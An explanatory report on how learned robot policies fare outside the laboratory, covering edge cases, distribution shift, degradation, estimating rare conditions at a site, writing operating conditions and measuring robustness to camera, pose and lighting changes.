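# Learned robots outside the laboratory: edge cases, partial failure and safety risk

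## What changes when a learned robot leaves the laboratory

A learned robot's movements come from a policy, a program trained on data. The policy takes in what the robot senses, such as camera images and the angles of its joints, and outputs the next movements. Policies can fold clothes, make coffee and assemble objects, but they work less reliably in homes, warehouses and streets than in the laboratories where researchers trained them. Anyone deciding whether such a robot is fit to leave the laboratory therefore needs to know how much of its performance depends on the conditions there.

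### How a policy learns a task

Most robots at work today do not learn. An engineer programs an industrial arm to follow a path, a fixture delivers every part to the same spot, and a cage keeps people out of the way. The International Federation of Robotics, an association of robot makers and national robotics bodies, describes the work as repetitive, fast and precise to the millimetre. If a part arrives three centimetres out of place, the arm misses it in the same way every time. The failure is crude, but an engineer can reproduce it and trace it to a line of the program.

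A learned robot arm gets its movements from examples. In the most common method, learning from demonstration, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded image is close to the movement the person made. The Stanford doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) credits large-scale training of this sort with the most compelling results so far in handling objects.

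In the thesis's notation, a policy is π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each possible action a given the state s that the robot senses. Many recent policies output h movements at once. The robot carries out the first k of them, then senses its surroundings again, and the policy outputs another h. If h is 16 and k is 8, and a cup starts to slide just after the camera image is taken, the robot makes eight movements before the policy can respond. Because the output is drawn from a probability distribution, the arm may also reach for the same cup from the left in one attempt and from the right in the next, so one success is weak evidence about the next attempt.

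Imitation also becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. A small error puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, so the policy's next output is likely to be worse. Agia says these compounding errors are why a single policy is often unreliable over a whole multi-step task. Some developers therefore chain together shorter, more reliable behaviours, but a new sequence often fails too, because one step depends on another in ways that nobody modelled.

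The other common method is simulation. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, the policy tries movements there, and a scoring rule rewards the ones that bring the task closer to completion. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damaging anything or hurting anyone. But simulated friction, light and soft materials never quite match the real ones, so the policy can perform worse on the physical robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, emphasizes the transfer from simulation to reality, along with reliability and safety. Developers often use both methods on the same robot.

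A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its builders usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot data. A single VLA can therefore attempt "put the blue cup on the upper shelf" and "wipe the table" without a separate program for each. The thesis, from March 2026, reports that VLAs are still highly sensitive to the shape, position and look of objects, to lighting, to the wording of the instruction, and to irrelevant features of the scene. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new generation of models from Google DeepMind in July, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* has since followed. The sensitivity of any current model therefore has to be measured on that model.

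### What researchers hold fixed

In the laboratory, a robot arm that puts cups in a cupboard stands on a bench beside the cupboard. The camera stays fixed on its bracket, the blinds are down, and the six cups are the ones used in the demonstrations. A researcher places them on marks on the bench, starts the policy, and keeps a hand near the stop button. Nobody else is within reach of the arm. After the attempt, the researcher returns the cups to their marks.

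A trial (also called a rollout or an episode) is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and the success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task as the tester defined it. Researchers keep other conditions, such as lighting, the same between trials so that they can tell whether a new policy is better than the old one. But these controlled conditions also raise the success rate. Resetting the scene after each trial keeps mistakes from accumulating. A cup left too near the front of a shelf would make the next cup harder to place, but in the laboratory the next trial starts with an empty cupboard. An attentive operator also ends a bad trial before anything breaks.

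Demonstration videos are even more selective. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene someone arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do. A laboratory success rate is much better evidence, but it still measures the policy together with the room it was tested in.

Outside the laboratory the supports do not all vanish at once, and different places remove different ones. The entries below describe typical cases.

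| | Warehouse | Home | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Mostly fixed, though knocks and wear shift it | Moves with the robot; lenses get greasy | Moves with the vehicle; rain and dirt reach the lens |
| Light | Fairly steady | Daylight, lamps and dark corners | Low sun, night, headlights, weather |
| Objects | A large, changing stock, mostly in packaging | Whatever the household owns | Anything that can stand on or cross a road |
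| Reset after each attempt | None; staff clear jams | None, unless a resident tidies up | None |
| Attentive operator | One person for many machines | Usually absent or remote | Absent or remote |
| Other people within reach | Trained staff, often behind barriers | Residents, visitors, children, pets | The general public |

Warehouses preserve more of the laboratory's order than homes or streets do, which helps explain why learned robot arms were deployed there early. Homes are in one respect less orderly than streets, because traffic has lanes, signals and laws, while a household has no comparable rules for where people leave things. Streets, however, involve higher speeds and heavier vehicles.

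### The terms, applied to the cups

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it now meets. For example, an arm trained on demonstrations with ceramic cups under a ceiling lamp might encounter a drinking glass in evening sun. Agia observes that even within the range of its training data, a policy can be in a part with few examples, where a change nobody would notice is enough to make its behaviour unreliable. This could happen with a cup whose handle faces the wall if only two of five hundred demonstrations included one.

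An *edge case* is an uncommon condition, or an uncommon combination of conditions, that the system may handle badly. An example is a wet glass that reflects the setting sun while another cup half hides it, even though wet glasses and sunsets are both ordinary. Edge cases overlap with distribution shift, but the two are not the same. If the owner moves house, the new kitchen is a distribution shift but not an edge case, because it becomes the condition the arm meets most often.

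*Operating conditions* are the places, objects, people, light, weather and tasks for which the supplier or operator says a robot is meant to be used. For the arm, they might be one kitchen, one cupboard, ceramic cups up to 400 grams, the ceiling light on and no children in the room. Agia uses a different term, "operational envelope", for the range of tasks and environments in which one can expect a policy to perform competently. A supplier can easily state conditions wider than the envelope, and much of the testing that a buyer should ask for is to find where the stated conditions exceed it.

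*Degradation* is a loss of quality, speed or reliability while the robot keeps operating. For example, the arm used to take fifteen seconds per cup and now takes forty, with three tries at each handle. A *partial failure* is an outcome short of full success in which the robot carries on, such as when it drops a cup in the sink and turns to the next one, or leaves the last cup on the counter. Degradation shows up across many trials, whereas a partial failure happens within one. Either can occur without the other. For example, an arm that hasn't degraded still drops a cup occasionally.

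A *hazard* is a state that can lead to injury or loss, and *harm* is the injury or loss itself. If a robot leaves a glass half over the edge of a high cupboard shelf, the glass is a hazard. It may stay there for a week before somebody opens the door and it falls on them, causing harm. In the laboratory, a researcher would have scored the placement as an error and removed the glass a minute later.

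### Three claims to test

Intertek, a company that sells testing and assurance, makes three claims about this move out of the laboratory in a post that also offers its services. It gives no figures for any of them. The claims may still be right, but the lack of figures and the commercial interest are reasons to test them.

Intertek claims that in use, "Edge cases aren't rare—they're constant." This could be true even if each edge case is rare, provided there are many different ones or the robot makes enough attempts. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. This calculation assumes the rate is the same in the laboratory and in use. Data on how often unusual conditions occur is needed to tell whether the rate gets worse in a real kitchen and how many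 of the mistakes come from those conditions.

Another claim, that learned robots degrade before they stop, has a plausible mechanism but is doubtful as a general rule. Intertek writes that systems break down "not completely, but just enough to create risk." A policy produces some movement for whatever image it receives, so a robot grasps an unfamiliar cup clumsily where a programmed machine might have halted with an error code. But Agia warns that failures of learned policies may arise abruptly and without clear warning, and describes robots that collide with their surroundings as well as robots that stall or drift off the task. The difference matters because the records a supervisor can use to catch a slow decline will not help with a failure that takes half a second.

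The last claim is that the same error does more harm in use than in a test. Intertek calls the consequences of laboratory failure "minor". *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish news article, similarly says that a chatbot's mistake usually wastes a few minutes, but that this changes when the same intelligence drives a motorised body of tens of kilograms beside people. Rachman and colleagues say an error that is costly in a factory could be deadly in a hospital. In outline, this is the least controversial of the three claims, but it does not always hold. A cup dropped in an empty kitchen hurts nobody, while a fast, heavy arm in a laboratory can injure a researcher who leans in to move a cup. The harm depends on who and what is within reach when the error happens, and on whether anyone corrects it in time.

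### Learned robots in use in late 2026

Figures for robots in general are a poor guide to the use of learned ones. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. It also counts almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as delivery carts and floor cleaners, shipped in 2025. Rachman and colleagues note that most deployed robots still belong to the older, single-purpose generation.

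Among the newer machines, self-driving taxis in big cities and warehouse robots that pick and sort goods are listed as already at work. Four-legged robots that inspect oil refineries are in early production, and humanoids that tidy a home are prototypes.

Amazon has about a million robots, according to Łysoń. In December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported that a new Amazon model with 62 billion parameters was running on 500 robots, which would be about one in two thousand, though other Amazon robots may use other learned software. Companies can also withdraw systems they have deployed. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. An update to the page on 25 February 2026 states that Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in operations, though it has kept the underlying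 technology. The update gives no reason, so Blue Jay is not evidence for any of the three claims.

Humanoids attract the most attention, but their sales and shipment figures are the least settled. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, according to a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone above 40,000 for the same six months. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. The federation's figure, for instance, covers only machines taller than 140 centimetres meant for commercial and professional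 work, and leaves out research and entertainment.

None of these counts measures how many robots do useful work on their own. HumanoidMegaHub, citing the market researchers at Counterpoint, attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and public venues. The International Federation of Robotics says in its release that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. In May 2026 the federation expected no mass adoption in factories or private households in the near or medium term.

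General-purpose AI models now control robots too. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's model ran a four-legged Spot robot that had to put drink cans in a pedal bin. The model first built a simulation of the bin and practised the step there. In another demonstration, it used a simple arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside, with no training on that task. It chose from a short list of ready-made movements, such as grasp and place, and checked a new camera image after each turn.

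General models may well shorten the list of edge cases, such as a fallen mug that could defeat a cup-stacking policy whose demonstrations all began with upright cups. But they also make distribution shift harder to identify. The owner of the cup arm could, in principle, look through five hundred demonstrations for a glass in evening sun, but nobody can do that with the training data of a model like Argon. Agia raises the same difficulty for any policy that starts from a large pretrained model, because its builders cannot readily tell whether current conditions resemble its training data.

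## Estimating how often a robot will meet unusual conditions

Intertek's claim that edge cases are constant in use can be true even though each edge case is rare, because a site may have many different ones. Whether it holds at a particular site depends on how many different rare conditions the site has and how long each one lasts. A buyer can roughly estimate both before the robot arrives.

### How rare conditions add up

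Suppose 200 different conditions could trouble the cup arm, such as a chipped handle or a cat on the counter, and each affects one operation in 1,000. (An operation here means putting away one cup.) Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so that meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of avoiding any one condition is 0.999. An ordinary operation has to avoid all 200, and the chance of that is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.82. The remaining operations meet at least one:

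1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

So nearly one operation in five (18%) is unusual in some way. Yet a tester who runs 50 trials in the same kitchen has only a 5% chance of meeting any particular condition on the list, and could reasonably think each one too rare to bother with. How many of the unusual operations fail depends on how each condition affects the policy.

About 1.7% of operations meet two or more of the conditions. There are 19,900 pairs, and each turns up about once in a million operations, so nobody will have tested most of them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example from self-driving cars. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. But a car should drive on after stopping at a fixed sign, even if someone is leaning on the pole, and should stay stopped if a construction worker is holding the pole.

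The number of robots in use also affects how often unusual conditions come up. A warehouse arm that makes 1,000 picks a day meets a condition that occurs once in a million picks about every three years, while a fleet of 500 such arms meets it every other day. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, a 2024 survey, includes scale in its definition of an edge case, which is a rare or novel situation that occurs often enough in full-scale use to need specific design attention.

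Real conditions are seldom independent. When the owner of the cup arm has guests, the robot meets unfamiliar glasses, dim lamps and people within reach all at once. Such correlation leaves the average number of conditions per operation at 0.2 (200 × 0.001) but concentrates them in fewer operations. If the 200 conditions came in ten groups of 20 that always appeared together, only about 1% of operations would meet any of them, and each of those would meet 20 at once. The share could be as low as 0.1%, if all 200 always coincided, or as high as 20%, if no two ever did. The 18% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore near the upper limit for how often something unusual happens, but it greatly understates how bad the worst operations are.

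A different problem arises when many robots meet the same unusual condition at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog that in some cases added to the congestion. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also went down and that the fleet had about 1,000 cars in the city.

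Averages can mislead when cars' problems are not independent. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the rest. About ten would need it at any moment, and hardly ever more than 20. A company that hired staff on that basis would be overwhelmed the first time one cause affected every car. Cars can also cause problems for each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to untangle if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

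### Conditions that last

Some unusual conditions affect only one operation, such as a chipped cup, while others persist, such as a knocked camera that stays crooked until somebody notices. If the robot works at a steady rate, the share of operations affected by a persistent condition is roughly how often the condition starts multiplied by how long it lasts.

If someone knocks the camera once every 30 days and staff correct it after 7, the robot works with a crooked camera for about 23% of its operations. If staff correct it after an hour, the figure is one hour in 720, or about 0.14%, even though the knocks are just as frequent. At 1,000 operations a day, a knock happens once in 30,000 operations, which looks negligible in a list of rare events, but with a 7-day delay the robot performs 7,000 operations before the repair.

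In a laboratory that resets the equipment after each trial, nearly all unusual conditions are brief. A researcher who sees that a camera is crooked straightens it and repeats the trial, so the condition hardly affects the measured success rate. A short acceptance test at the customer's site may also miss the problem. If the camera is crooked for one continuous week in a month, a three-day test at a random point in that month would miss that week entirely about two times in three.

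Cameras get knocked in practice. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) reports that camera calibration was the team's biggest difficulty in one of the competition's tasks. The team suspected the free-standing tripod that held one camera, since a slight bump could spoil the calibration. Because recalibrating took a long time, they wanted a procedure that takes less than five minutes, which would shorten each episode of miscalibration. They also wanted a more rigid mount, which would make such episodes less frequent. A small shift may not affect performance, however. In *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), researchers calibrated once for all their physical experiments and noticed no loss of performance despite slight shifts from vibration.

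Dirt and wear build up more slowly. Partansky and DeGrosse, of the company Sorting Robotics, write that fine particles collect in places that gave no trouble during short tests, and that thick liquids behave differently after ten hours than after one. In the cannabis production they serve, calibration can drift towards the legal limits on dosing while every sensor still reads normal. They also describe identical systems at two sites with similar volumes, whose performance diverged because one site kept to its cleaning schedule and replaced worn parts early while the other postponed both. They give no figures and they sell such systems, but the comparison suggests that an estimate from one site may not apply to another, because how long a fault lasts depends on the people who maintain the machine.

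Daylight changes within a single session. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four policies on a small robot arm one November morning, with the lamps on and the windows unscreened. The light on the bench rose from 477 lux in the first set of trials to 556 lux in the last, which began about an hour and a half later. Daylight varies more over a year, and a log from November does not include June light levels. Clothing also changes with the season, and Koopman mentions heavy parkas in summer and shorts in winter as things a training set can easily lack.

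Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish sudden changes from slow drift, such as actuator wear. They also note that a robot's successive observations are correlated, which breaks the usual statistical assumption of independence. A thousand operations in one afternoon therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent observations would.

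### Drift inside a laboratory

*The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration that conditions drift even where people try to keep them constant. Two of Google's robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, using the same software and learned model throughout. Google's engineers compared the success rate in earlier periods with that of the last two weeks. If nothing relevant had changed, most of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference would have included zero, but only one did.

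The robots did best in weeks 13 and 14 and worst in weeks 9 and 10, so a researcher who had tried an old model in the bad weeks and a new one in the good weeks would have reported progress. When the engineers shuffled the same trials into random groups, the differences disappeared, which suggests that the change over time was real. Bose and Kuang list bumps, wear, lighting and battery charge as things that can affect results, but they do not trace the drift to any of them. They add that more trials would have narrowed the intervals but not removed the drift.

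Careful laboratories now design their tests to limit the effect of changing conditions on comparisons between policies. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes tests in random order, with evaluators who did not know which policy was running. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), researchers ran every version of a policy from one starting arrangement before moving to the next, so that changes in light, wear and the operator's attention affected all versions about equally. Without such controls, according to *CLIFT* (2026), small differences in placement, lighting or wear can hide the real difference between two methods.

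All this makes a comparison between policies fair, but it is less useful to a buyer who has one policy and wants to know how well it will work next March. Bose and Kuang concede that an absolute success rate depends, to an unknown degree, on the state of the world at the time of measurement. To apply such a rate to a new site, the buyer needs a record of the conditions at both the test site and the new one.

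### Conditions nobody has seen yet

In practice, every list of conditions is missing some, although the first calculation assumed that all 200 were known. Manufacturing Dive reports that Ultra Robotics, a Brooklyn company, tested a box-sorting robot for a couple of weeks and found no problems. At the customer's site, the suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package it picked up. Label glue takes time to set, and the labels in the laboratory had been on their boxes for weeks. Fauna Robotics' robot could get up from most floors but struggled on one office's rough carpet. A Standard Bots customer used an acidic compound that melted the robot's seals.

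Nobody can list such conditions in advance, but there is a way to estimate how much room is left for them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, while working on German ciphers:

share of the next observations that will be of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen can be estimated as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose someone logs 1,000 picks in a warehouse and sorts the objects into 60 kinds, of which 12 appear only once. The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. At that rate, an arm that makes 1,000 picks a day would encounter about 12 objects a day of kinds missing from the log.

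If we remove one pick at random from the log of 1,000, there is a 12 in 1,000 chance that its object is of a kind that doesn't appear in the other 999. This suggests that a robot with 999 picks behind it would meet a new kind of object on its next pick about that often.

If a particular condition never appears in the log, the number of operations logged still gives an upper limit on how often it is likely to occur. For example, if 1,000 independent operations include no wet glass, wet glasses could still turn up in as many as 3 operations in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The absence of a condition from a short log is therefore weak evidence that the condition is rare.

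The Good–Turing estimate is part of a wider method of estimating frequencies. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) cites a proof that this method performs nearly as well as one with prior information about the true probabilities. The method helps mainly with rare items, and ordinary counting is better for common ones.

The estimate assumes independent observations. If the log lists 30 photographs of the same odd package as separate observations, that kind of package no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. The person keeping the log should count encounters instead of images.

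The estimate also depends on how finely conditions are divided into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from unseen kinds to kinds with too few examples, and test it on data from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the share of data in kinds with too few examples rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in kinds with fewer than five examples, and they found the same figure in records of 275 hospital admissions. Pal and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the method is general. It may be due as much to dividing small datasets finely, since with enough kinds every observation is unique and f₁/n reaches 100%. A buyer should fix the kinds before counting, and separate two cases only if there is reason to think the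 robot would handle them differently.

### The heavy tail

Here, a distribution is heavy-tailed when there are so many rare kinds of event that together they make up a large share of all events. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary cars to show why this could make testing ineffective. Each car has driven a billion test miles and met an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 surprises in total.

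The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each kind came up about ten times in testing, so the engineers may have fixed them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, and only about 1% of them came up in testing. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

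Both cars had the same failure rate before the repairs, but a developer can tell which situation applies by counting the surprises seen only once. For the first car, almost none of the 100 kinds would have appeared exactly once. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind. A buyer can ask a supplier for this count from its failure records.

The example assumes that each repair covers only one kind of unusual condition. A policy that generalises well could do better, because training on one reflective object may help with others. Koopman allowed for some of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he expected developers to benefit from inferring whole classes of unusual situations from those they had observed. He also put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. By 2026 he was firmer, and wrote that robotaxi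 companies had found too many edge cases to catch them all. But few robots work in surroundings as open as a public road. For an arm that handles one firm's stock, the distribution of unusual conditions may well have a lighter tail, and the arm's own log is better evidence of this than arguments about self-driving cars.

### Logging a site

The estimate starts with a log of operations, ideally recorded by a camera placed where the robot's camera will be. The log needs about 3,000 independent operations to have a 95% chance of including a condition that occurs once in 1,000 operations. It should cover delivery days, night shifts and cleaning.

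The number of operations in a log is a misleading sample size for conditions that last. A month's log of 30,000 operations that includes one knocked camera contains only one observation of a knock, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from once every five days to once every three years. The log should therefore record when each such episode starts and ends, and maintenance records from similar sites can help narrow the range.

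The log should record measurements close to what the policy receives. On the second morning of his experiment, Cowling switched off the lamps and screened the windows, which cut the average light on the bench from 519 lux to 45. The average brightness of the images fell far less, by 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera, probably because both cameras had automatic exposure switched on. The images taken in normal light were 47% more saturated in colour than the training images, at nearly the same lux. A light meter would have flagged the darkened morning but missed this larger change in colour. Cowling recommends comparing image statistics with the training recordings and recording the camera settings, which can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera.

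The next step is to list the factors. The road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 has three main headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer for the work itself, because a farm machine drives and harvests at the same time. A robot arm also needs that layer, to cover the objects it handles, and another for its own state, such as the condition of the camera mount and gripper pads. The buyer should then compare the list with a description of the training data because, as Koopman points out, an object can be common in the world and still missing from the data.

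The next step is to turn each factor into a share of operations. These figures are invented and describe a warehouse arm that runs day and night.

| Condition | How often it starts | How long it lasts | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label too fresh to hold | 1 package in 1,000 | One operation | 0.1% |
| Low sun on the bench | Daily, 60 days a year | 40 minutes | 0.5% over the year; 2.8% in those 60 days |
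| Hazy lens | From the sixth day after each weekly cleaning | 2 days | 29% |
| Crooked camera, found after a week | Every 30 days | 7 days | 23% |
| Crooked camera, found by an hourly check | Every 30 days | Up to 1 hour | Up to 0.14% |

The fresh label is the only entry that looks like a classic edge case, and it matters least by this measure. Cleaning the lens every five days would help far more than any amount of training on labels. Seasonal problems such as the sun need separate figures, because the yearly average is much too low for the weeks when they occur.

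### Writing the operating conditions

Engineers of self-driving vehicles call the stated operating conditions an operational design domain, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines as the part of the surroundings in which engineers designed a system to work safely. ISO 34503 uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions a vehicle will actually meet, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains. For a robot, the site log describes the conditions it will meet, and tests have to establish which ones it can handle. If 4% of logged operations fall outside the stated conditions, the buyer can expect to need an alternative to the robot for about that share of operations.

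A list of conditions is also ambiguous unless it comes with a rule for conditions it leaves out. Felske and colleagues describe the two rules in the vehicle standard ASAM OpenODD. A restrictive definition excludes anything not on the list, while a permissive one includes it. A supplier who writes "not for use with knives" under a permissive rule has accepted responsibility for wine glasses, wet sponges and every other object not listed. The restrictive rule is safer for a learned robot because it excludes unseen kinds of conditions by default, but a person or program must still notice when one occurs.

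The conditions sketched earlier for the cup arm should also include dry cups only, a camera check every hour, and a rule that excludes everything else. The hourly check is needed because the 0.14% figure depends on it. A limit on average image brightness, say within 10% of the training recordings, should replace "the ceiling light on", which is a poor guide to the images the policy receives.

Felske and colleagues then compare the written conditions with concrete scenarios and revise whichever is incomplete. For a robot arm, the log is a good source of scenarios. The comparison should include combinations of conditions, since a policy that copes with dim light and pale cups separately can still fail on a pale cup in dim light. If the written conditions only list a separate range for each factor, they include that combination even if nobody has tested it.

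### Removing the variation instead

Operators can remove much of this variation. Fixed lamps and blinds keep the lighting steady, standard containers replace a thousand package shapes with a few, and a robot cart that keeps to marked aisles never enters the loading dock. If such measures removed 180 of the original 200 conditions, the share of operations that meet at least one would fall from 18% to about 2%.

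*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens trial in an Erlangen factory, where a pair of robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and fit it into a cardboard package. The team added light panels and fixtures that held the box and the bin in place. For the first round of training, they also simplified the pile by using fewer bags, avoiding awkward positions and settling the contents on one side. The production line had dense piles of scrambled bags, so they later removed these simplifications, and the final success rate fell short of expectations. The light panels and fixtures could not remove the variation in the bags, and continuing to arrange the bags by hand would have meant people doing much of the robots' job.

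Other restrictions have the same kind of drawback. Somebody has to fill the standard containers. A vehicle on restricted routes cannot serve some addresses, and Waymo paused its robotaxis in the area during the power cut, when people might have wanted a ride home. If 30% of a household's washing-up is glass, an arm restricted to ceramic cups can do at most 70% of the work, and the owner has to sort out the glasses first. Excluding a condition is worthwhile only if it substantially lowers the success rate, and a site log cannot measure that effect.

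## Measuring how much a change in conditions costs

A site log shows how often a condition occurs. To find out what the condition costs, a tester runs the robot with and without it and compares the success rates. As a first approximation, the two numbers multiply:

overall loss = share of operations affected × drop in success rate

Suppose a crooked camera lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. If it affects 23% of operations, as in the warehouse example, the overall success rate falls by 4.6 points. If hourly checks cut that share to 0.14%, the drop is only about 0.03 points, and there is little reason to train the policy to cope with crooked cameras.

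### Setting up the test

The tester uses the log to choose which factors to test, such as the camera's angle, the light and the objects, and picks a few severity levels for each in physical units, for example a camera turned by 2, 6 and 10 degrees. It is best to fix these levels before running the policy, because adjusting them afterwards can make almost any policy look robust or fragile. The factors have no common scale, so there is no way to tell whether a 10-degree turn is a bigger change than halving the light. A ranking of factors by how much they reduce performance therefore depends partly on the levels chosen. Taking the levels from the log helps, because the ranking then compares changes that occur at the site.

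The tester then changes one factor at a time and pairs each changed trial with an otherwise identical one that uses the same cup, starting place and instruction. Without pairing, a few difficult cups in one group could be mistaken for an effect of the lighting. In simulation, the two trials can also share the random numbers the policy uses to pick its movements. On a physical robot, the tester can only mark the positions and alternate changed and unchanged trials, so that slow drift affects both.

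Combinations come last. If two changes act independently, each removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present:

expected success under both = success under A × success under B ÷ normal success

If a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 72% with a turned camera and 63% in dim light, its expected success rate with both changes is about 50%, assuming their effects multiply. A result well below that means the two changes make each other worse. There are too many combinations to test them all. Seven factors at three levels each give 21 single changes and 189 pairs, and testing each pair 20 times would take 3,780 trials. Pairs that often occur together in the log should be tested first.

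NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that testing each variable in isolation quickly becomes intractable at scale. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) varies many factors at once in simulation, then trains a neural network to estimate which values are associated with success and which with failure. This method needs many trials, as does estimating any success rate precisely. NVIDIA calculates that 90% success over 70 trials gives a 95% confidence interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. Over 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

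### Camera position and starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change to LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On the original tasks, the models succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of trials. The ten included OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π0 and π0-fast from the company Physical Intelligence. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the same changed tasks.

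The table averages the published results for individual models. The drops come from the first round of tests in 2025. The success rates come from a final set of 10,030 tasks, which Fei and colleagues filtered and rebalanced after that round.

| What changed | How | Average drop, ten models (points) | Success, ten models of 2025 | Success, six models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Farther away, moved around the scene, or turned | 62 | 26% | 58% |
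| Robot's starting pose | Different joint angles | 60 | 27% | 60% |
| Image noise | Blur, jitter and similar distortions | 40 | 49% | 82% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 30 | 59% | 80% |
| Light | Strength, direction, colour, shadows | 30 | 67% | 95% |
| Wording | Instruction rewritten | 25 | 63% | 84% |
| Background | Textures of walls and table | 23 | 72% | 88% |

Some changes caused near-total failures that the averages don't show. In the first round, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

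Changes in camera position and starting pose probably hurt performance most because both alter the link between the policy's input and the movement it should make. When the camera moves, the cup appears somewhere else in the image, though it hasn't moved on the table. A policy that has learned to reach left for a cup at the left edge of the image will then reach for the wrong place. A different starting pose requires a path to the cup that no demonstration covered. Dimmer light or a new tablecloth changes neither the cup's position in the image nor the path to it.

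Other experiments by Fei and colleagues support this explanation. For five of the models, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene lowered success only slightly, but moving the target object lowered it a lot, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where the target would be. They also seem to have ignored much of the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The fairly small drop for reworded instructions therefore does not prove that the models understood them.

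A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. When the scene camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. With the scene camera blacked out, three models that had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

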